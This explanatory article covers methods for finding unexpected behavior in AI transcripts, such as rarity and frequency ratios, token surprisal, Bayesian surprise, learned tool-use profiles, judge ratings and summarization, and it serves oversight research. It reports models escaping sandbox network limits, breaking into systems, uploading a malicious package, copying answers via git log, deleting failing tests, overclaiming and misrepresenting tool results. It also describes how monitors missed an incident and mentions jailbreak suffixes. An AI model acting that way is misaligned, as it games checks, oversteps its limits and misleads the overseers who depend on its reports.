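# Ranking AI transcripts by surprise to find unexpected behavior

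## Why search transcripts for behavior nobody specified

A transcript is the full record of one run of an AI model: the prompts it received, its replies, any reasoning it wrote out, and any tool calls and their results. AI developers and the institutes that test their models collect far more transcripts than people can read. They can write many of their questions in advance, such as whether the model refused the task, and software can then answer these for each transcript. Searching for unspecified behavior means looking for wrong or strange things a model did that nobody thought to ask about, and someone must choose which few transcripts to read.

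### Where transcripts come from

Most of the difficulty comes from agents. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, and decides for itself how to complete a task. An agent fixing a bug might list the files in a folder, open one, change a line and run the tests. Each of those steps, a tool call and its result, is an action.

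The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on tasks such as software engineering and data analysis, and mostly reports the share of attempts that succeed. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the same tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long; one AISI case study covered 6,390. The success rate alone can be misleading. Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for studying AI systems, examined transcripts from InterCode, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that evaluators often use to assess cyber risk. The agent had been calling software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding them raised the solve rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%, so the test environment had caused some of the failures that seemed to be due to the model's limits.

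Training produces even more transcripts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anthropic described these attempts as its most abundant source of data on a new model's behavior in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The attempts also reveal reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Claude Mythos Preview occasionally got around the network restrictions of its training environment, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

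Transcripts also come from real use, both inside and outside the developer's company. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months. Outside researchers have fewer transcripts to study. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examines 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

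Real use matters because it contains situations that no test designer set up. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model as an agent. Those tests missed the most concerning behavior Anthropic eventually saw, which it discovered only during monitored internal use. Anthropic explained this partly by saying that many of the worst behaviors are rare, so spotting them takes many transcripts.

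### The arithmetic of reading

Anthropic's review of that model's training sampled "several hundred thousand" transcripts. Suppose the number is 300,000 and a person spends five minutes on each:

300,000 × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is twelve and a half years for one reader.

Five minutes is also far too little. Transluce noted that a single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading a 200,000-token transcript takes about ten hours. Some transcripts are much longer. In a worked example from Dubois and colleagues, agents attempted 40 security puzzles ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens allowed per attempt. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an evaluation of AI research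 skills that generated almost 13 million tokens. Anthropic reported that the runs in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

Reading a random sample works well for finding common behavior but can easily miss rare behavior. If something happens in 5% of transcripts, a reader who opens 60 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and at five minutes each the reading takes an afternoon. If a share *p* of transcripts contains the behavior, the chance of missing it entirely in *n* random picks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Claude Mythos Preview attempted to get around its network restrictions at a rate of 0.05%. Someone who read 500 transcripts, which would take a full working week at five minutes each, would have about a 78% chance of seeing no attempts. For successful attempts, which had a rate of 0.01%, the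 chance of seeing none would be 95%.

So the order of reading matters. A method that moved a handful of those episodes into the top hundred entries of a list would save weeks of reading, even if most of the other entries were harmless.

### Named failures and unnamed ones

People who search transcripts do two different jobs, and tools that are good at one can be useless for the other.

The more familiar job is checking for a failure that somebody has already named. The simplest check is a rule, such as a search for certain words. When agents scored unexpectedly low on the security puzzles, Dubois and colleagues read a few transcripts, noticed agents declining to continue, and searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found some refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. The usual remedy is a judge, a language model that rates or labels each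 transcript against written criteria and so can recognize refusals in words the rule's author never listed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI reviewers of this kind to look for cheating in its evaluations, because manually reviewing every transcript was infeasible. Zhang's study also measured behaviors that had already been named, evading monitoring and overselling success, and found severe cases of each in around 2% of sessions.

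The other job is to discover failures that nobody has named. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) calls this "unsupervised monitoring", by analogy with machine learning that finds structure in unlabeled data. Software selects candidates, and a person decides whether any of them is a problem. Accuracy is hard to measure because no list of right answers exists yet, so *Hodoscope* counts how many actions a reviewer has to inspect before reaching the first confirmed problem. Once a reviewer has found and described a failure, a judge can go back and count it.

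Some evidence suggests that good checks for specified behaviors catch a lot. OpenAI told IT Brief UK that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, plus others that might have escaped notice. But employees report only what they recognize as wrong. A failure that neither they nor the writers of the monitor's instructions had thought of would be missing from both the reports and the flags, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

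Anthropic has described one such gap. Its models' break-ins happened during exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their prompts that they had no access. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope, and Anthropic could write such a test only after the break-ins.

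### The "git log" example

An obvious shortcut is to ask a capable judge to report anything suspicious. Zhong and colleagues tried this on a form of cheating that was already public, and the result shows what makes the task difficult.

The setting was SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The research group Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write the repair. The benchmark then runs tests on the repaired code. The code comes in a Git repository, which stores the project's past versions, and the command `git log` lists that history. In some setups the history included versions from after the bug was fixed, so an agent could look up the human programmer's solution and copy it, which is plain reward hacking. This happened in the first evaluation of the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1, which ran on outdated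 copies of the test environment.

Zhong and colleagues picked a transcript from that evaluation in which the agent used `git log` to retrieve the correct repair. They gave the action, word for word, to a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked it to look for suspicious or problematic patterns. The judge rated the action non-suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". When they asked again and included the issue report, which describes the known exploit of using `git log` to fetch the answer, the judge immediately flagged the action.

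This is limited evidence, because it comes from one judge assessing one action without the rest of the transcript. The experiment also didn't include honest uses of `git log`, so we don't know whether the better-informed judge would have flagged those too. The first verdict was understandable, since programmers run `git log` all the time. It was cheating here because the history contained the answer, which nobody had told the judge. Zhong and colleagues offer a different explanation, that this exploit may have been too thinly documented for the model to have seen it in training. Under either explanation, somebody had to discover the leak before the judge was useful. They conclude that judges may well improve, but that nobody can assume they will catch a kind of misbehavior they have not been primed to recognize.

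Monitors can also miss the kinds of failure they are designed to detect. Anthropic tested monitors for sabotage and extreme recklessness on its break-in transcripts. They would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitors to find no real harm.

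### Surprising does not mean bad

When nobody can say what a failure looks like, it is natural to look for unexpected behavior instead. This approach flags some harmless behavior and misses some failures that are unsurprising.

Plenty of surprising behavior is harmless. In an example from Transluce, GPT-4o failed a task repeatedly and then began to produce nonsense about "chestnut facts". A reader would notice that transcript, and it may help explain how the model breaks down, but the behavior hurt nobody. Some surprises are even welcome. Anthropic's list of unusual events in Claude Mythos Preview's training includes a case in which the model began a task involving harmful content, recognized this partway through and reversed its work.

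A bad behavior can also be so common that it surprises nobody. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 runs in which eight models each attempted 100 research tasks. Overclaiming was an established failure in 625 of the runs (78.1%), and five other kinds of failure each appeared in more than two-thirds of them. Ranking those transcripts by how rare their content is would put the honest reports at the top. Comparing the models helps little if they all overclaim at similar rates. A judge given a clear definition of the failure works better in cases like this.

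Whether 78% is surprising depends on what one expected. Someone who assumed that research agents report their results accurately would find the figure startling. A surprise score, meaning any number used to rank transcripts by how unexpected their content is, is therefore meaningless without a stated baseline, which could be the same model's other transcripts, a different model's transcripts, or a written description of how the model should behave.

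### The order of work

That choice comes first because every later step depends on it. The next step is to condense the transcripts, since neither people nor software can directly compare records of several hundred thousand tokens. One way is to have a language model summarize them. Another is to turn each text, or its summary, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For example, if two agents search different projects for the definition of a function, the embeddings of those actions should be close together. A cluster is a set of transcripts or actions whose embeddings lie close together, and a person can often characterize it after reading a few of its members.

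Once the material is condensed, software can rank it, and people can start reading at the top. The ranking can use simple signs of surprise. Dubois and colleagues suggest opening successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Anthropic worked on a larger scale, using Claude Opus 4.6 to summarize its training transcripts and rate every summary for "surprising or concerning" behavior. Several researchers read the summaries and related transcripts.

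Anything a reader finds this way still needs to be confirmed. The reader has to check the original transcript, because a summary can be wrong, and establish what the agent did and whether the task allowed it. Dubois and colleagues warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence and that claims about trends need systematic statistical analysis across transcripts.

The last step, estimating what the search missed, is the hardest because an empty result looks the same whether the failure is absent or the method cannot detect it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and reported three incidents. It expanded the search to roughly 481 million only after it came across a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first search had overlooked.

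## Choosing a measure of surprise

A surprise score compares each observation with an expectation, called the baseline. Changing the baseline can move an action from the top of a reading list to the bottom. The baseline can come from other transcripts, a written description, the probabilities a language model assigns to text, or what a judge learned in training.

Data mining researchers met this problem long before language models, because their programs extracted far more patterns from databases than anyone could use. The University of Regina's guide to measures of interestingness, which draws on a survey by Liqiang Geng and H.J. Hamilton, distinguishes between peculiar, novel and surprising patterns. A pattern is peculiar if it is far from the other patterns under some distance measure. It is novel to a person who did not know it and could not have inferred it, and surprising to a person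 whose knowledge or expectations it contradicts. Software can compute peculiarity from the data alone. Novelty and surprisingness also depend on the person, and no known data mining system represents everything its user knows. Automatic scores therefore either measure peculiarity or use a substitute for the person, such as a language model.

### Rarity and frequency ratios

The simplest expectation is the collection itself. If a share p(x) of all actions are of kind x, then

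rarity(x) = −log₂ p(x)

This is the surprisal of x, in bits. Each halving of the frequency adds one bit.

With two groups of transcripts, one group can supply the expectation for the other:

log ratio(x) = log₂ [p_new(x) / p_old(x)]

A score of 0 means both groups do x equally often, and a score of 1 means the new group does it twice as often.

An invented example shows how far the two can disagree. Suppose someone has sorted 10,000 actions from an old coding model and 10,000 from a new one by kind. Four of the kinds are:

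| Behavior | Old model | New model | Rarity in new model (bits) | Log ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine test run | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Switching language mid-task | 1 | 1 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Reading the answer from the project's history | 5 | 250 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Deleting failing tests | 300 | 300 | 5.1 | 0 |

Ranking by rarity puts the language switch, a harmless oddity, first by a wide margin. The cheating comes second, barely ahead of the test deletion. Only the cheating stands out by log ratio. The test deletion is plainly bad behavior, but neither measure singles it out because it is fairly common and both models do it equally often.

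Real models do both. In its review of Claude Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic saw the model delete failing tests instead of fixing the underlying problem, and put non-English characters in the middle of code. Anthropic described the test deletion as consistent with earlier models. If the rates were also similar, the test deletion would have scored near zero in a comparison with those models.

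The Regina guide lists several measures related to the log ratio. Relative risk is the plain ratio, which is 50 for the cheating. The odds ratio divides the odds of the behavior in one group by the odds in the other, and is about 51. Lift divides the new model's rate by the rate in both groups combined. It is only 1.96, and it cannot exceed 2 when the two groups are the same size. A threshold that suits one of these measures may therefore be useless for another.

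All of these measures are unreliable when counts are very small. If the old model had never switched language, a single switch by the new one would make the ratio infinite. Adding one to every count is a crude fix. The switch then scores 1 bit, and the cheating still scores 5.4 bits.

A more serious weakness is that someone had to sort the actions into categories first. Suppose they had no category for reading the answer from history and counted those actions as "inspecting the repository", along with 2,000 honest inspections by each model. The counts would be 2,005 and 2,250, and the log ratio would fall to 0.2 bits. Two later methods don't require named categories. Kernel density estimation compares how densely two groups fill each region of an embedding space, and perplexity differencing compares the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text.

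### Surprise at the level of words

A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, so it can supply an expectation for any text without categories. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the standard definition for a token tᵢ:

surprisal(tᵢ) = −log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Calling the model "surprised" means only that this probability was low. Perplexity turns the average over N tokens into a single number for the whole text:

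perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)]

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing, on average, among ten equally likely tokens.

Average surprise is a poor measure for transcripts because a short odd passage barely changes the average of a long transcript. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* examines the strings of gibberish that attackers append to prompts to get past a model's refusals. It models such a prompt as an ordinary request with a perplexity of about 10, followed by 28 tokens with a perplexity of about 25,000. If the request is 14 or 15 tokens long, the whole prompt has a perplexity of roughly 1,700, which is easy to spot. Adding the same 28 tokens to an ordinary transcript of 200,000 tokens raises its perplexity only from 10 to 10.01.

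Scoring short passages or single tokens solves that problem but exposes another, because token surprisal gives odd wording high scores. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that the agent will now report that the tests pass, spread evenly over 16 phrasings. Whichever phrasing the agent uses had a probability of 5%, so it scores 4.3 bits, although the 16 phrasings taken together would score only 0.3. Katz discusses this effect as surface form competition, in which variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS" split the probability of a single answer. Conversely, a false report in a stock phrase can score low, since the phrase is predictable whether or not it is true. A list ranked this way tends to start with typos, random file names and foreign words. In the four-behavior example, the language switch would probably come first again, while `git log` is such an ordinary command that its tokens might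 score very low.

Subtracting entropy removes part of this effect. Entropy is the surprisal that the model's own probabilities predict on average at a given position:

entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t), summed over every possible next token t

entropy-relative surprisal = surprisal − entropy

If an agent picks one of 1,024 equally likely file names, the surprisal and the entropy are both 10 bits, so subtracting the entropy leaves a score of zero. If the model was almost certain of one name but the agent used another with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the surprisal is still 10 bits but the entropy is close to zero, so the score stays close to 10. The correction also helps with the 16 phrasings. If a single alternative has the other 20% of the probability, the entropy is 3.9 bits and the score drops from 4.3 to 0.4.

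*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* calls the measure "surprise-surprise" and scales it by vocabulary size, so that normal text scores near 0 and bizarre text near 1. When the small model GPT-2 supplied the probabilities, tokens in the requests typically scored about −0.2 and tokens in the gibberish about 0.5, which separated the two more cleanly than surprisal alone. But gibberish is easy to detect, and the measure still gives a high score to a misspelling in a predictable place and can give a low score to a fluent lie.

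In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried other ways to fix token surprisal for agents. They argued that function words and formatting dominate the average, so they dropped common words, numbers and highly predictable tokens before averaging. They also pointed out that surprisal can stay low while an agent fails, for instance by repeating the same step in a loop. To catch such failures, their score adds measures of repetition and of mismatch between a tool call and its result. It takes the largest signal at each step and gives most weight to the worst steps.

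They tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Across three models, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one 67% to 81% of the time. A score based on entropy did so 47% to 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. It therefore predicts task failure better than entropy does, but the benchmark already records task failure, so the result is little evidence of whether it can find misbehavior that nobody has named.

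Tayebati and colleagues also split average surprisal into two parts:

average surprisal = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

Average surprisal per token is H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P), where Q is the true distribution of the next token, P is the scoring model's distribution and H is entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q log(Q/P), measures how far Q departs from P and is zero when the two are identical. If a model scores text that it sampled from its own unmodified probabilities, Q and P are the same, so average surprisal equals entropy. The model's own probabilities can therefore show where it was uncertain, but detecting strange habits requires probabilities from another source.

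### Changes of belief

Rare events often teach an observer nothing. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, built their definition of surprise around this point. They measured how far an observation D changes an observer's beliefs about a set of hypotheses M:

Bayesian surprise = KL(P(M | D) ‖ P(M)) = Σ P(M | D) log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

P(M) is the observer's belief in each hypothesis M before seeing the data D, and P(M | D) is the belief afterward. The unit of surprise, called a "wow", corresponds to a doubling of belief in one hypothesis. This measure depends on what a particular observer expects at a particular time, so the same data can surprise one person and not another.

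The four behaviors show how surprise differs from rarity. A reviewer who receives unlabeled logs might start with a 10% chance that they come from the new model and a 90% chance that they come from the old one. Suppose the first action is an agent reading the answer from history, which the new model does 2.5% of the time and the old one 0.05%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the logs come from the new model rises to 85%, a surprise of 2.2 bits. If the first action were a language switch instead, the chance would stay at 10%, because both models switch at the same rate. The surprise would be zero, even though the switch has a rarity of 13.3 bits. In their 2009 journal version, Itti and Baldi wrote that only data that substantially affect beliefs yield surprise, however rare the data are.

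Repeated observations also stop being surprising. A second case of reading the answer adds only 0.2 bits for this reviewer, because the first already moved the reviewer's belief most of the way. Itti and Baldi's example was randomly colored pixels, which keep setting off feature detectors but soon stop being surprising. They tested the measure by tracking people's eyes as they watched video. They found that 72% of all gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise, rising to 84% where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot. The measure predicts human attention to images quite well, but the experiment did not test it on text.

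The main obstacle for log review is the need for a list of hypotheses. A reviewer who had never considered that a model might copy answers would have no belief about it to update. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes a variant, postdictive surprise, that compares an observer's predictions before and after an update, rather than the observer's beliefs about a model's parameters. This removes the need to reason about parameters, but someone still has to decide what to predict.

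Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, used a language model as the observer. Their system invents hypotheses about scientific datasets and writes code to test them. It asks the model n times whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the test results, and asks n times again. The number of "true" answers, k, then defines two Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability:

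before: Beta(1 + k_before, 1 + n − k_before)

after: Beta(1 + k_before + k_after, 1 + 2n − k_before − k_after)

The surprise score is the divergence of the second distribution from the first, but it is zero unless the average belief crosses 50%. Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before seeing the results and never afterward. The average belief falls from 75% to 41%, and the score is 4.6 bits. If the model still answers "true" 3 times afterward, the average falls only to 55% and the score is zero. The rule is conservative because the second distribution includes the earlier answers, so the new ones have to outweigh them.

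This indirect method did far better than asking the model directly. Annotators with graduate training in science or engineering were surprised by about 67% of the findings the system reached by maximizing belief change, compared with 11% when the system steered by asking the model whether it was surprised. The experiment involved claims about datasets, not agents' behavior, but it is a reason not to treat a model's answer to "is this surprising?" as a measurement.

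Their score compared every finding with the model's original beliefs, so restatements of an earlier discovery kept counting as new, and anyone reading down a list would keep meeting them. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave the model up to 25 of the most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. More than half of the original surprises disappeared and some new ones appeared, so the total fell by about 37.5%. Experts agreed that earlier findings would have informed their view of 30% of the supposed surprises in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

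Replacing the old score with the new one did not alone make the search more productive. The search became about 31% more productive on average only when the system also filtered out hypotheses that earlier findings had made predictable and favored ones unlike those it had tested. A team reviewing transcripts would have a similar reason to update its baseline after each confirmed finding and to choose varied cases, so that the other 249 copies of one exploit do not fill the list.

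### A learned profile of normal tool use

An expectation can also be a set of rules that software learns from good behavior. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) borrows this approach from computer security. The system needs only a record of an agent's tool calls, in order, with their inputs and outputs. One test agent directs patients to hospital departments by looking up symptom keywords, analyzing the patient's description, and then consulting one or more departments.

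From harmless runs, the system first works out which tools must follow which. Orthopedics and psychiatry can come in either order, so it places them on the same level and splits a visit to both into two short sequences. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each sequence occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. For a new run, the system checks the order first and the conditions second:

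abnormal = (order breaks the learned structure) or (conditions do not fit)

A run fails the first check if it consults a department before looking up the symptoms, and the second if it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the hospital agent's abnormal runs, and 97% of its flags were correct. Without the profile, the same model caught 78%. On a second agent, which handles purchase requests, the profile raised the share caught from 76% to 93%. In a company's security exercise, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted disruptions to an agent's sequence of steps, including one that put the final report before the verification it was supposed to describe.

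A yes-or-no answer doesn't rank the transcripts, however. The hospital results imply about 10 false alarms per 300 harmless runs, a false-positive rate (the share of harmless transcripts that a method flags) of around 3%. At that rate, 100,000 harmless transcripts would produce over 3,000 flags, with no order in which to read them. The researchers also designed the abnormal runs, and they did so for agents with narrow and stable workflows. A coding agent has many more legitimate ways to do its job.

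A profile also counts any bad behavior in its examples as normal. One built from the old model's logs in the four-behavior example would include 300 deletions of failing tests. Even the five cases of reading the answer would make that sequence familiar, so only the check on conditions could flag it. The profile would also miss a language switch that changed no tool call.

### A judge's rating

The most flexible measure is to give a judge the transcript, or a summary of it, and ask how surprising it is. Written as a formula, the rating is

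rating = the number r with the highest P(r | instructions, transcript)

Katz's method uses these probabilities directly. It computes the surprisal of every point on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and picks the point with the lowest. The spread of the probabilities is also useful, because higher entropy across the scale tended to mark the ambiguous items in Katz's tests. An average weighted by the probabilities would help break ties when thousands of transcripts receive the same whole number.

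The formula contains no explicit baseline. The judge's expectations come from its instructions and from what it absorbed in training, which nobody can inspect. In the `git log` example, the judge flagged the exploit only after its prompt described it. A judge that would itself delete a failing test may not find it surprising when another model does. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem when Claude Opus 4.7 graded how well Claude Opus 4.8 followed the company's constitution. The grades might inherit the grader's biases, and a model that reasons like its grader might score well for that reason alone, although Anthropic doubted that this explained much of Opus 4.8's strong results. Ratings from different judges are not directly comparable because each judge has a different baseline.

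Instructions can supply some of the missing baseline. A judge could receive typical transcripts for comparison, or a description of what the task allows. It could also predict what the agent will do before reading the transcript, much like AutoDiscovery, though someone would have to choose the questions it answers.

Developers often ask about surprise and concern together, as Anthropic did when it scored its training summaries. This helps in the four-behavior example, where deleting failing tests is common in both models and so will rank high only if the developer also asks about harm. Asking about harm also lets a reader rank the language switch lower. In the Regina guide's terms, concern is closer to utility, which depends on the user's goals and not on what the user already believes.

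A single combined rating loses information, because a 7 could mean strange and harmless or familiar and bad. Separate ratings for how strange and how bad the behavior is would let a reader sort by either. Neither rating helps when the judge does not recognize the behavior, as with `git log`. The frequency ratio can still put that behavior first, because it does not depend on judging whether the action is wrong.

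## Summarizing transcripts and scoring the summaries

Some agent transcripts are too long for a language model to read at once. In recursive summarization, a model summarizes each part of a long transcript and then summarizes those summaries, until the result is short enough for a judge to score and for a person to read in a minute or two. People can then read the summaries in order of score.

### Monitoring computer use with summaries

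In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer for its users. Four months later, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described how the company watched for abuse. The usual monitors are classifiers, which check one exchange at a time for harms specified in advance. They work badly when the harm lies in a pattern across many exchanges. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a single request looks the same in both cases.

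In hierarchical summarization, a language model first condenses each exchange, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the languages used. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the kinds of use and the harms they might cause. The report cites representative exchanges so that a person can check its conclusions.

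The model also assigns a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews the case. Its prompt defines the tiers, gives examples, and includes an instruction to flag plainly harmful use that the definitions leave out. In one example from Sumers and colleagues, the system flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which their specification had not explicitly covered.

That is encouraging but modest evidence about unanticipated failures. Nobody had put explosives on the list, but any capable model can flag buying the ingredients as something that might be dangerous. The `git log` exploit was harder to catch because the command looked routine. The rest of the traffic was not a hard test either. Apart from known testers, the most harmful real use the team had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

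When a report suggested a violation, the reviewer read the exchanges it cited and a random sample of the others. This kept the review from relying only on evidence picked by the model whose conclusion was in doubt.

### From training transcripts to a reading list

Reviewers of training use the same technique to find out what the model did, rather than what a user did. They rank only a sample of the transcripts, so they will miss any failure that the sample left out. A behavior that occurs once in a million training episodes has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300,000 transcripts. Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks or stages of training, so it helps to take some transcripts from every task and stage. Reviewers who do this have to reweight the results before estimating how common a behavior was in training overall.

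People looking for a specific kind of failure can sometimes search every transcript instead of sampling. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search for break-ins, in which the company scanned all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. This filter worked because internet access leaves recognizable text in a transcript.

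The next step is to split each long transcript between actions, so that every tool call stays with its result. For example, a transcript of 2.5 million tokens makes 50 parts of 50,000 tokens each. A model summarizes each part in 500 tokens, then condenses the resulting 25,000 tokens into a final summary of 500, one five-thousandth of the original length. The final summary should include step numbers so that a reader can find the right place in the original.

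A judge then scores the final summaries. It could also score each part before the model merges them, and the transcript could take the highest of those scores. A brief but alarming episode would then still count if the merge dropped it, but long transcripts would have more chances to score high by mistake. If a harmless part has a 1% chance of getting a high score, a transcript with 50 such parts has about a 39% chance of getting at least one.

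Scoring is necessary because reading every summary would still take too long. A 500-token summary takes about a minute and a half to read. At that rate, 300,000 summaries would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years. Reading the top 1,000 would take 25 hours, plus any time for reading the original transcripts.

### Scoring and ordering the summaries

A team that asks for separate ratings of strangeness and harm still has to rank the transcripts, and adding the two ratings would lose the distinction again. A simple solution is to sort by each rating separately and read the top of both lists. Another is to set a low minimum for harm and sort everything above it by strangeness. That removes many harmless oddities, but it also removes any failure whose harm the judge didn't recognize.

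Judges can also compare summaries in pairs instead of rating them one at a time. Choosing the more surprising of two summaries is often easier than deciding whether one deserves a 6 or a 7, and the judge doesn't have to use the scale consistently across thousands of ratings. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since 300,000 summaries form about 45 billion pairs. An efficient sorting method would still need around 5 million comparisons, and it would assume that the judge's answers never contradict each other.

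A practical compromise is to rate everything once and compare only the top 1,000, which takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons with an efficient sort. If the judge is inconsistent, a statistical model can estimate a score *s* for each summary from the results:

P(i ranks above j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(sᵢ − sⱼ)])

Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a summary whose score is 2 higher has about an 88% chance. Judges may favor whichever summary comes first, so the team should run each comparison in both orders.

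Comparisons also help with ties, which are common when a judge can give only whole numbers. If 1% of 300,000 summaries receive the top score, 3,000 are tied. Averaging several ratings of each summary would break some of these ties, as would the probability-weighted average described earlier. If neither is practical, the readers should take the tied summaries in random order. The ones they read are then a random sample, so they can estimate how many of the rest are worth opening.

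Even a perfect order can waste the readers' time if one oddity keeps recurring. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reported for attempts to get around network restrictions, a sample of 300,000 would contain about 150 of them. If they all scored highly, the first 150 entries could describe the same trick. Search engines face a similar problem with near-identical results, and one remedy is to subtract a penalty for similarity:

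adjusted score = score − λ × (highest similarity to anything already on the list)

Suppose scores run from 1 to 10, similarity runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 5. After the first network bypass goes on the list, a second bypass with a score of 9 and a similarity of 0.95 drops to 4.25. A fabricated citation with a score of 6 and a similarity of 0.2 drops only to 5, so it goes on the list next. A cap on the number of transcripts from each task would also help, because a badly designed task can produce the same odd behavior hundreds of times.

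However, removing repeats can hide the attempts that succeeded. At Anthropic's rates, about 30 of the 150 attempts would have succeeded. Someone who read five of the 150 at random would have about a one in three chance of seeing no success, and might conclude that the model never got through. Once the readers have identified a behavior, a judge should therefore examine every copy.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview's training

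The fullest public account of this method in use is the training review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. The review covered several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training to decide what to look for in the model's later use.

Anthropic gave rates for the most serious findings. The last column shows what they would mean in a sample of 300,000.

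| Behavior | Share of training episodes | Expected number in 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access that the task had blocked | about 0.2% | 600 |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | about 0.05% | 150 |
| Succeeding in getting around them | about 0.01% | 30 |

In every bypass Anthropic observed, the model used its internet access only to complete the task. The technique matched one Anthropic saw in a separate test, where another AI model explicitly asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a way out. Anthropic did not report which discovery came first, so the review is good evidence that summaries can reveal this behavior in training, but weaker evidence that they revealed it first.

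In the blocked-access cases, the model sometimes found a way to a command line when it had only a graphical interface. It also inserted commands into the arguments of tool calls and recovered information that the task had deliberately hidden. It sometimes did these things even when instructed not to. The 0.2% figure is the share of episodes that the summarization tool flagged, so the true share could be higher or lower, depending on the tool's accuracy.

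Anthropic also described a group of overeager behaviors. The model made sweeping changes when the task called for a local fix, entered placeholder data into what appeared to be live systems, and made unjustified assumptions without telling the user. It also misrepresented tool results, deleted failing tests, and sometimes went back and forth between answers.

Besides the language switches and the reversed harmful task mentioned earlier, Anthropic saw these lesser oddities at least a few times each:

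- It silently reinterpreted problems that it thought contained typos.
- It invented missing input data and carried on as if someone had supplied it.
- It cited sources or tools it had not consulted.
- It retried a failed action hundreds of times, despite mounting evidence that the action could not succeed.
- It kept producing repetitive nonsense after finishing a task.
- It argued its way around an explicit rule by reading the words narrowly.

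Anthropic already knew about most of these behaviors from earlier models. This is to be expected, since the judge was asked for "surprising or concerning" behavior but its baseline did not include the company's past findings. The list still shows the method's breadth, because few people would think to write a separate check for silently corrected typos.

Anthropic reported no clear deceptive or highly surprising actions except ones roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. Actions aimed at solving the task can still deceive a user, for example by fabricating data or misrepresenting tool results. The finding is evidence against hidden goals, and its strength depends on whether the summaries would have preserved signs of them.

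### Later training reviews

Anthropic continued to review training data for later models, with more emphasis on behaviors it could name and count. One of these is grader awareness, or reasoning about how a grader will score the work. The *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 found that grader awareness increased during training.

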